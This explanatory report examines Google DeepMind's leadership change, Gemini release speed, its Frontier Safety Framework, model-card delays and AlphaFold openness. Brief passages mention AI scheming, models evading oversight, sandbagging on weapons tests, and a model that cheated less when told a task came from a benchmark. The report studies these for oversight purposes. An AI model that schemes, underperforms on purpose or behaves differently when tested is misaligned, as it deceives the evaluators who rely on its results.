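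Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" because he thought AGI was close and the next steps were critical. Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis would keep running the drug company Isomorphic Labs and advising Pichai and Kavukcuoglu. Google did not connect the change with the late model, and a spokesperson said the two departures were unrelated to each other, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). But Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work".

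The press mostly saw a company in trouble. In June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's co-leads, to OpenAI, and in the same week it lost John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold scientists, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of money, they were tired of being behind, and they hoped to join companies before they went public. Google answered that it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Both accounts could be true, since a laboratory can keep most of its researchers and still lose several of its best. Alphabet's shares were down about 5% during the day and closed 4% lower, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026).

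*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a gentler account of the move, citing two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said it had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. They also said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and had been gradually handing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in talking about products.

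This version is kinder to Hassabis personally, but it weakens the case that his presence kept Google careful. He had failed to get a binding structure for DeepMind, so he relied on trust and on taking part in decisions. If Albergotti's sources are right, he was already withdrawing from decisions about Gemini while he was telling interviewers how rigorously the last steps to AGI should be taken. One engineer told Nolan they had never noticed him among the desks of the people who work on Gemini. Google disputes that he was absent, and says he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Someone in his position can also influence a release without walking past people's desks. But such influence is hard to see, and in August he lost most of his formal authority over Gemini as well.

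Hassabis may do more for his plan in his new job. Isomorphic Labs is the closest he has to the narrow, useful AI he wanted more of, and an adviser who doesn't have to ship a model can argue more freely for slowing down. Dean made a related point about his own departure when he told The New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), which is much the same freedom DeepMind's founders had once wanted.

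### Gemini 4, and what the speed has bought

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the reorganisation. It first gave access to a small group of testers working on cyber defence, and intended to add subscribers to its most expensive plan once satisfied that the model was robust (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), and it published a safety report that month.

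Letting defenders in first was a sensible precaution, because a model that finds security holes can help whoever gets it first. It was also a proper staged release, which Google had not managed with AI Overviews. But the general release came only 13 days after the announcement. In July Hassabis had proposed giving outside experts up to 30 days with a model. Some testers may well have started before the announcement, so we can't conclude that they had less than 30 days. Still, two weeks is very little time to discover a problem, understand it and decide to delay the release.

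Fast releases have also done people a lot of good. On a test of changes to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74% of the time. Google's model cost an average of $2.36 per task and Anthropic's cost $11.84, so a small company could get the same success rate for a fifth of the price. Google also made a security version of the model, with controlled access, for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. When users complained that Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its text allowance too quickly, Google used the complaint in its work on 3.5 Pro within weeks. A laboratory that waited ten years between steps would not help users or learn from them in the meantime.

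More than 8.5 million developers were building with Google's models each month by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). This figure measures use rather than how much anyone benefits, but people who build with a model month after month presumably find it worthwhile.

The Gemini app kept growing anyway. It had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, and Pichai and Hassabis put the figure above 950 million in messages published in August 2026. Google had gained some 300 million users in under a year, although by the end of that period its flagship model was late and some of its engineers feared the company was falling behind. Most people evidently don't choose a chatbot by its coding score, and Google can reach them through its search engine and phones regardless of the rankings. It could probably have safely waited longer between models than the people working 60-hour weeks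 believed.

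## How thoroughly are Google's models tested before release?

Since May 2024 Google DeepMind has had written rules, called the Frontier Safety Framework, for models that might be capable of severe harm. The first version credits Hassabis and Legg among the leaders of the work. The framework is the closest the laboratory has come to turning Hassabis's careful plan into a procedure. Staff test a model, compare the results with a limit they set earlier, and add safeguards if the model gets too close to that limit. Google now publishes far more about these tests than it did in early 2025. But the framework leaves nearly every important judgement to Google, and it has become vaguer about when the company would stop.

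### How the framework works

The current rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), deal only with severe or significant harm, so glue on pizza is a matter for other Google policies. They cover four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- manipulation that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with large-scale harm as a result
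- AI that speeds up AI research, or that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend

For each risk, staff work out how a model could lead to a disaster and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. That minimum is the critical capability level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

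Google tests models only at intervals, and they may improve a lot in between. If it tested a model in January and June and looked only for the critical level, the model could cross that level in February and nobody would find out for four months. So Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level and uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model has reached that threshold.

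The first version of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, set the width of this margin. Google wanted tests that a model would pass while it was still more than three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in "effective compute", away from the critical level. Effective compute is a single number that combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model two to two and a half times as large. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the sixfold margin would last a little over nine months.

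The margin is real only if testers find out what the model can do at its best. An attacker may give it better tools than the testers did, or make more attempts. Suppose a model can break into a practice network on 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly conclude that it can't. With 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Under the framework, evaluators should therefore give models suitable tools and enough computing power, and allow for improvements that other people might make later.

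When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans include two kinds of protection. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft, because anyone who has them can remove the model's safety training. Deployment measures protect against misuse of the released product, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them.

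If the model reaches the critical level itself, Google must also write a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after an internal body accepts this argument.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and its safeguards stayed active. There is nothing wrong with releasing a model at that stage, since the alert threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, but Google should examine the next model more closely.

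The framework also gives Google the easier option of moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Sometimes that will be correct, because the original threshold was too sensitive. But Google would be changing the threshold for a model it wants to release, and the framework doesn't include the threshold values.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

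Google has revised the framework three times. These are the changes that matter most for Hassabis's plan.

| Version | Risks covered | When Google tests | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
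| 2.0, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; deceptive alignment | "Regularly" | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; treats misalignment as exploratory | For a new model's first outside release, and again if a later version is materially more capable | The rules for response plans do not mention a hold |
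| 3.1, April 2026 | Combines AI research and misalignment; adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Before a new model's first outside release, with exceptions; later versions only if they might undermine the earlier conclusion | No mention of a hold, but release requires internal approval |

The last column shows that Google's language about stopping development weakened with each version. The first version said plainly that development might have to stop, though it also let Google use "other protocols" instead, which could mean running a more precise test. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) listed stopping only as something a plan might involve, and the next version's rules for response plans left it out.

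Google can reply that it still won't release a model until the appropriate internal body finds the risk acceptable. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't apply in the same way to development. If people could misuse a model, Google requires adequate deployment measures only before releasing it outside the company. It can keep developing the model and using it internally as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. It may judge that security adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

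This is hard to reconcile with a commitment Google made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a few days after it published version 1.0 of the framework. Google, along with other companies, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The promise still stands, but the framework no longer describes how Google would carry it out.

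Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If a rival already offers a similar ability with few safeguards, Google DeepMind treats the extra risk from its own model as probably low. This is sound reasoning for a single release, because people who would misuse the ability can already get it elsewhere. But if every laboratory reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the race to cut corners that Hassabis was worried about in 2017.

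The limits have become harder to check. In 2024 a model would reach the first level for AI research if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The 2025 version's example was doubling the rate of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.1 requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. Version 2.0 defined the cyber level as cutting the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more, but that number has also been removed. Google also dropped a level for models that could rent computers and run copies of themselves without help.

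There is a reasonable case for some of this. The old numbers were largely guesses. Harm is also what matters in the end, and a model that made hacking ten times cheaper might do little damage if defenders had the same model. But outsiders can dispute a claim about costs much more easily than a claim about "additional expected harm at severe scale".

The later versions are better in other respects. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the first version was mainly about people misusing models, and the second added the danger that a model might deliberately undermine human control. It also required a safety case for every critical level related to misuse. Version 3.0 called its levels for misalignment illustrative and attached no conditions to them. Version 3.1 has a proper procedure that begins at a lower level of ability. Once a model understands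 its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control, Google must assess the risk periodically. These assessments cover risky uses inside the company, where a model can do damage without being released.

Version 3.1 also lists a description of Google's internal governance among its improvements. The description is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, including one for AGI safety. Version 3.1 instead refers to "the appropriate governance function", so readers can't tell who would be responsible for rejecting a plan.

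### One evaluation in detail: has Gemini sped up AI research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an evaluation of whether the company's AI was speeding up AI development. This bears directly on Hassabis's plan, because faster development would leave less time to understand each model before the next one arrived.

The relevant limit is "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). A model reaches it if people have used it to make overall AI progress substantially faster than it used to be. Google recommends much stronger security for such a model, because a thief could use it to build other models. A model reaches a higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

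Most tests of dangerous abilities count how many set tasks a model completes. For the ability to speed up AI research, the framework also allows Google to use evidence about its own progress. A determined criminal might put more effort into getting a model to hack than Google's testers did, so a hacking test has to allow for abilities the testers missed. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so if the model hasn't accelerated Google's work, it probably hasn't accelerated anyone else's.

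The main subject of this evaluation is Google, so there is effectively only one trial. There is no otherwise identical company whose researchers work without Gemini, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more chips, more staff or a good idea.

Google reported of Argon that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On these findings, Argon was below the limit, because reaching it requires a substantial acceleration.

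The two findings are compatible because people can watch an AI agent finish a day's work in an hour or two while the whole project speeds up only moderately. Suppose agents take over 40% of the work in a research project and do it ten times as fast. That part now takes 4% of the project's original time, and the rest still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% as long and is about 1.6 times as fast. To double the overall speed, the agents would have to take over about 56% of the work.

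This may also explain an apparent contradiction. Six weeks before it published the Argon findings, Google had said that loops of AI agents accelerated the work on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both statements could be true if the agents sped up one part of the work. But most people would say that a project running 1.6 times as fast had been significantly accelerated. Under the 2025 rules, people could at least have compared that figure with the example of a doubling, but now Google decides what "significant" and "substantially" mean.

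A small change of wording also weakens the limit. In version 2.0, a model reached the limit if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development; in version 3.1, the wording is only "has been used". A model that could double the speed of research but had not yet been used would have reached the old limit but not the new one. Google would have to use the model and then notice the acceleration, which could easily take months, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold.

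### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Tests do little to reassure the public if nobody outside the company can read the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and known limits.

Google had promised several times to publish such information. In July 2023 it and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Google later endorsed similar principles drawn up by the G7. At the Seoul summit, according to Fortune (2025), it again promised to disclose its models' abilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments.

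Two weeks after the release, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before launch, using development tests and "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". On 2 April, eight days after the release, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) had already said that Google DeepMind was prioritising readiness and proactive risk assessment. Legg was one of its four authors. The commitment may well have been sincere, but the company had not yet published a risk assessment of its best model.

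Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the whole 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington campaign group, pointed out to Fortune that the card lacked important results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. To him this suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release, and still hadn't. He said Google might instead have done the tests but now be withholding results until a model was available to all users. Google was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a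 preview.

The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed on 17 June, 12 weeks after people had started using the model.

Sixty British parliamentarians responded to the delay that August with an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time reported. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside organisations that had tested each model and give the dates. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

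Whether Google broke its word depends partly on what counts as releasing a model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results, and a company could argue that an experimental version isn't a deployment, but the legislators had the stronger argument. A model that can help someone build a weapon can do so even if it is labelled a "preview", and Google had opened its model to the public before telling them anything about its safety tests. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped those tests, but Bankston and everyone else outside the company could only guess. Model cards are supposed to solve that problem.

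Google has since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists the cards and the dates of their latest updates, gives 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, the day of its release. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September 2026, the day Google announced the model, and Argon's is dated 13 October, the day of its general release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, introduces Google's approach to Argon's safety and security.

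Argon also shows why the legislators wanted a definition of deployment. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google's Fairwind Program gave cyber defenders a version without the usual guardrails before the model's general release. They had a good use for it, since Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. Version 3.1 of the framework allows Google to skip the full capability assessment before releasing a model to a small number of trusted testers, if it considers the risk acceptable. Google may have completed the assessment anyway. But if a company counts only general availability as a release, it can publish its safety report on time even though the most powerful version of the model is already in use.

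### Who checks Google's work?

Google can choose whether to involve outside testers. Version 3.1 says Google "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", where appropriate, and sets no minimum time for them to examine a model. This falls well short of the period of up to 30 days that Hassabis proposed in July 2026.

Google does use outside testers. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and had obtained assessments from firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. A writer on the Substack newsletter thezvi was glad that the safety results came out with the model this time, but was disappointed at how little Google said about external testing and couldn't understand why it didn't name the institutions. The names in the launch announcement don't help much if readers of the results can't tell which group found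 what, or how long it had to test.

The Argon report gives more space to independent testing. After an overview, it has about a page each on outside tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognised the weapons tests as tests or deliberately did badly in them. By contrast, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found half a page on external evaluations in a 17-page Google model card. The card had two pages on safety evaluations and eight on frontier risks, and Google had published a separate 45-page paper on whether models could understand their situation and act stealthily. Anthropic had published a 29-page alignment assessment of one model and another 25 pages on its safeguards.

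Page counts are a crude measure, because a long report can still leave out the most important result. The institute uses them as evidence for its broader AI Safety Index. It collects information on several dozen indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. Independent experts grade each company in each area, and the average is the company's overall grade. Google DeepMind got a C− in July 2025 and a C that December, behind Anthropic and OpenAI both times. In July, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as humans.

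These grades depend on the panel's opinions and on what companies choose to disclose. A laboratory that tests well in private but publishes little will score badly, though outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that tests badly. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so Google might fairly object to being graded by it. The comparison with Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because the same panel judged both companies by the same method and Anthropic also faced competition.

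Outside criticism of a specific argument is probably more useful than a grade. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined the laboratory's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it. They start from the principle that a safety case should convince a reader, with evidence, that the risk is within an acceptable limit. That standard is harder to meet than approval by a committee inside the company. Their public review is also the kind of criticism Hassabis had in mind when he spoke at Stanford of the best minds examining each other's ideas.

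But an argument from inability works only while models are too weak to scheme successfully. The laboratory has to make it again for every more capable model, and one day it will be false. Reviewing one safety case thoroughly is valuable, but outsiders would have to do it again for each stronger model Google released.

More regular checks may be coming. Under a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, Google and five others have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month. The companies must also set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The usefulness of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors may examine the models themselves or only check that Google followed its own procedures. If they can only check procedures, they could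 confirm that the appropriate governance function had approved a release without learning whether the approval was justified.

### Are the steps still small enough to learn from?

The whole framework relies on the assumption that AI's general abilities will not make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort rise gradually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the long paper behind the April 2025 post by Dragan and colleagues, states this assumption. If it is right, a laboratory can study each model, find its problems while they are still manageable, and correct its methods before building the next. An alert threshold also makes sense only under this assumption, because a model that jumped from harmless to catastrophic in one step would already be dangerous when it crossed the threshold.

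The assumption is a limited one, because it ties progress to effort and not to calendar time. The paper explicitly allows for AI systems taking over AI research and making a great deal of progress in a short time. Each step could then be as small as before relative to the work behind it, and still arrive before anyone had studied the previous one.

The assumption seems to be holding up fairly well on the narrower question of sudden jumps. The capabilities of Google's models have mostly grown gradually, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed an alert threshold in cybersecurity without reaching the critical level. There are some warning signs elsewhere, though. In peralice's small and tentative experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that its task came from a benchmark, whereas the previous version's behaviour hardly changed. Evaluators need a model's behaviour under test to stay stable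 from one version to the next, but a modest improvement in general ability can apparently come with a large change in that behaviour.

Time is the more serious problem. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), four weeks after Argon's general release. Under version 3.1, Google counts two releases as versions of the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google can use lighter tests to decide whether a full assessment is needed.

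This sensibly avoids repeating months of work after a trivial change. But several small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them seeming big enough to justify a full assessment. The framework addresses this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully assessed, which captures their combined effect as long as the lighter tests are good enough to detect it.

Four weeks is probably enough time to run those tests, but far too little to learn why a model behaves as it does. In 2024 Google proposed to stay at least three months of fine-tuning ahead of any critical level. If AI doubled the speed of fine-tuning, that margin would shrink to six weeks.

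## Can outsiders check the work, from AlphaFold to Gemini?

Google runs most of the safety tests on Gemini itself and decides how much of the results to publish. AlphaFold 2, the system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, faced much harsher scrutiny. Outsiders set the questions and kept the answers secret, and once DeepMind published the program, anyone could download it and look for faults.

### The protein-folding problem and the CASP contest

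A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell joins in the order its genes specify. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as digest food or fight an infection. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For about fifty years, researchers had tried to predict the shape from the order alone.

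Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, thinks the problem had everything AI needed: an enormous number of possible shapes to search, a measurable goal, and decades of experimental results to learn from.

In 1994 structural biologists started a contest called CASP to measure progress in predicting protein structures. Every two years the organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public. They give entrants only the amino acid sequences, and assessors compare the predicted shapes with the real ones. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls the contest doubly blind, because the assessors also don't know whose predictions they are judging.

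DeepMind's first AlphaFold led the field in 2018, but Kohli writes that it was too inaccurate to be useful to scientists. A team under John Jumper completely redesigned it for the 2020 contest.

To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the real structure and measure how far each amino acid is from its proper place. If a protein has N amino acids, at distances d₁ to d_N from their proper places, one common measure of the overall error is the root-mean-square deviation:

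√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

Squaring the distances penalises large mistakes heavily. One amino acid that is 4 ångströms out adds as much to the total as sixteen that are 1 ångström out. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in 2020 was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. AlphaFold 2's typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms.

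CASP also uses a score out of 100 called GDT, which averages the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. If those percentages were 70, 90, 96 and 100, the prediction would score 89. AlphaFold 2 averaged about 88 over 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. A small error can cost points at the strictest distance and none at the others, so a score of 88 doesn't mean that 12% of the protein was wrong. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, found many of the predictions essentially indistinguishable from the experimental structures.

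Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that biologists had made public after DeepMind collected its training data. The median error they reported rose to 1.46 ångströms, partly because they were now scoring whole chains. The program also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and over 10,795 chains these estimates matched the real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

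The team also learned something about how the program works by removing parts of the network to see how much accuracy fell, and by following the predicted shape from layer to layer. For one protein the right shape appeared early, while for another the shape changed several times and settled only near the end. But AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining the physical process that produces it. Hassabis wants researchers to understand each step before they take the next, and AlphaFold 2, his best example, only partly meets that standard.

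### Why DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code with the paper in July 2021. A week later, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied the program to almost all human proteins. Decades of experiments had determined structures for only 17% of the amino acids in those proteins.

The team had planned to offer predictions the traditional way, with biologists sending in a sequence and getting back a shape. Hassabis told Abram that he did a sum on his phone during a meeting and realised it would be less work to predict everything and put the results in a free database, which the European Bioinformatics Institute now hosts. At ten seconds per protein, the 200 million known proteins would take one machine about 63 years, so 64 machines could finish within a year.

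In the Stanford conversation published by McDowell, Hassabis said AlphaFold's protein structures would have been "hugely valuable to keep proprietary". But he thought one organisation could have explored only a small part of their uses. DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold on structural biologists' public data, and he felt the company should give something back.

Openness helped people check the program as well as use it. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and Nazim Bouatta of Harvard built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that outsiders could train. A version trained only on the spirals in proteins (alpha helices) could still predict the rough geometry of the flat sections (beta sheets), the biotechnology magazine GEN reported in *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Researchers could therefore test, without DeepMind's permission, whether the program had learned something general or was just recalling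 shapes it had seen.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time the paper came without the code, and outsiders could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial purposes, up to ten times a day. They could choose small molecules from a fixed list but could not enter their own, although predictions for new molecules were among the paper's central claims.

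Ten predictions a day is plenty for a biologist interested in one protein, but at that rate, repeating a test as large as the one with 3,144 chains would have taken more than ten months.

Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. Six days after publication, he and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, and thought the paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website. They objected to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper for results that scientists could not reproduce. The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of how the program works, but they expected it would take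 months to turn that into a working program. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers many factors, including biosecurity. In her statement, which Retraction Watch printed in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), she did not say which factor had decided this case. Nature later argued in an editorial that private money pays for most research and much of it is never peer reviewed, so journals should encourage companies to submit their work. That aim is reasonable, but AlQuraishi pointed out that Nature expects academics to provide their code, and he feared that an exception for companies would lower standards throughout the field.

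Biosecurity is a poor explanation for offering AlphaFold 3 only through a website. Jumper told reporters that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety, and had concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. The company said the website-only release balanced access for researchers with protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

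After the letter collected more than 500 signatures, Kohli and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's chief AI officer, said on X that they were working on releasing the model for academic use within six months. A critic in ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* warned that the post was not a binding agreement. Isomorphic Labs announced the release on 11 November, within the six months. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. A user at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that approval took two or three days (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

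A three-day wait is a minor obstacle for academics, so the protesters got most of what they asked for. But for six months scientists had to rely on a paper they could not properly test, and they got the code only because so many of them complained.

### What Google publishes about its general models

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google's researchers introduced the transformer, specified the network's layers and their sizes, named the public training data, and reported that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips. The researchers also released the code. A university group could rebuild the system and check the results, and OpenAI could use the design for the models behind ChatGPT.

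Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 contain many pages of test scores, but they describe the design only in outline. They omit the size of the main models and the exact contents of the training data, and Google did not publish the code or weights for those models. (It does publish the weights of a smaller family, Gemma, which outsiders can study in detail, though their findings may not hold for a much larger model.)

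Few people could afford to rebuild Gemini even if Google published full details of how it was made. But those details would let outsiders examine the model much more closely. With access to the training data, for example, they could check whether it contained questions from a test used to evaluate Gemini.

In 2022 DeepMind was responsible for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, Sifted reported. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. "I cannot imagine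 us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said, as excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

The laboratory reportedly blocked a paper critical of Gemini's abilities compared with GPT-4. It also blocked one about security weaknesses in ChatGPT, to avoid appearing hostile to a competitor, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

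The company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that, under the new rules, researchers learned early which work they could publish and so didn't waste effort. It also said it gives other companies time to fix security flaws before it discloses them. *Shifting Tides*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, gives this fuller version of the reply. The accounts of particular blocked papers come from anonymous sources, but the company acknowledged that its policy had changed.

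Six months is a long delay when Google may upgrade a model after two or three. But blocking unflattering papers does more damage, because it can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose Google's researchers complete 20 fair comparisons between Gemini and a rival, and each model wins ten. If the laboratory blocks eight of the ten that Gemini lost, readers see 12 papers, and Gemini wins in 83% of them. Publishing hundreds of papers a year would not correct this bias. Drug companies have caused the same problem in medicine, where researchers must now often register a trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear.

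Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the start-up Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under its new research restrictions (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). AlphaFold 3 was already some evidence for her view a year earlier.

Many of Google DeepMind's London staff had signed agreements not to criticise the company, which could keep them from talking publicly about concerns they can't publish. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that dozens of them had joined an internal discussion of these clauses. One employee told the newspaper that the public often can't learn about possible harms unless staff speak out, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. It isn't clear whether Google would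 enforce the clauses, or legally could. Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed its contracts for new staff, though researchers wanted it to change the old ones too. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori, the research engineer who spoke out about Google's military work, with helping to force the reversal on former staff.

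### Could less openness slow the race?

In January 2026, while still chief executive, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of components such as memory chips and a retreat from open research were both slowing AI progress. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said, because society had a lot to sort out before AGI arrived. Albergotti suggested that these limits might act as "natural guardrails". Hassabis called the reduced sharing "a shame" but understandable, and attributed it to commercial pressure.

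Hassabis already had doubts about open publishing before ChatGPT, when he complained of freeloaders, so he did not invent them to defend Gemini. But a decision made to protect sales is not a safety measure just because it also slows someone down.

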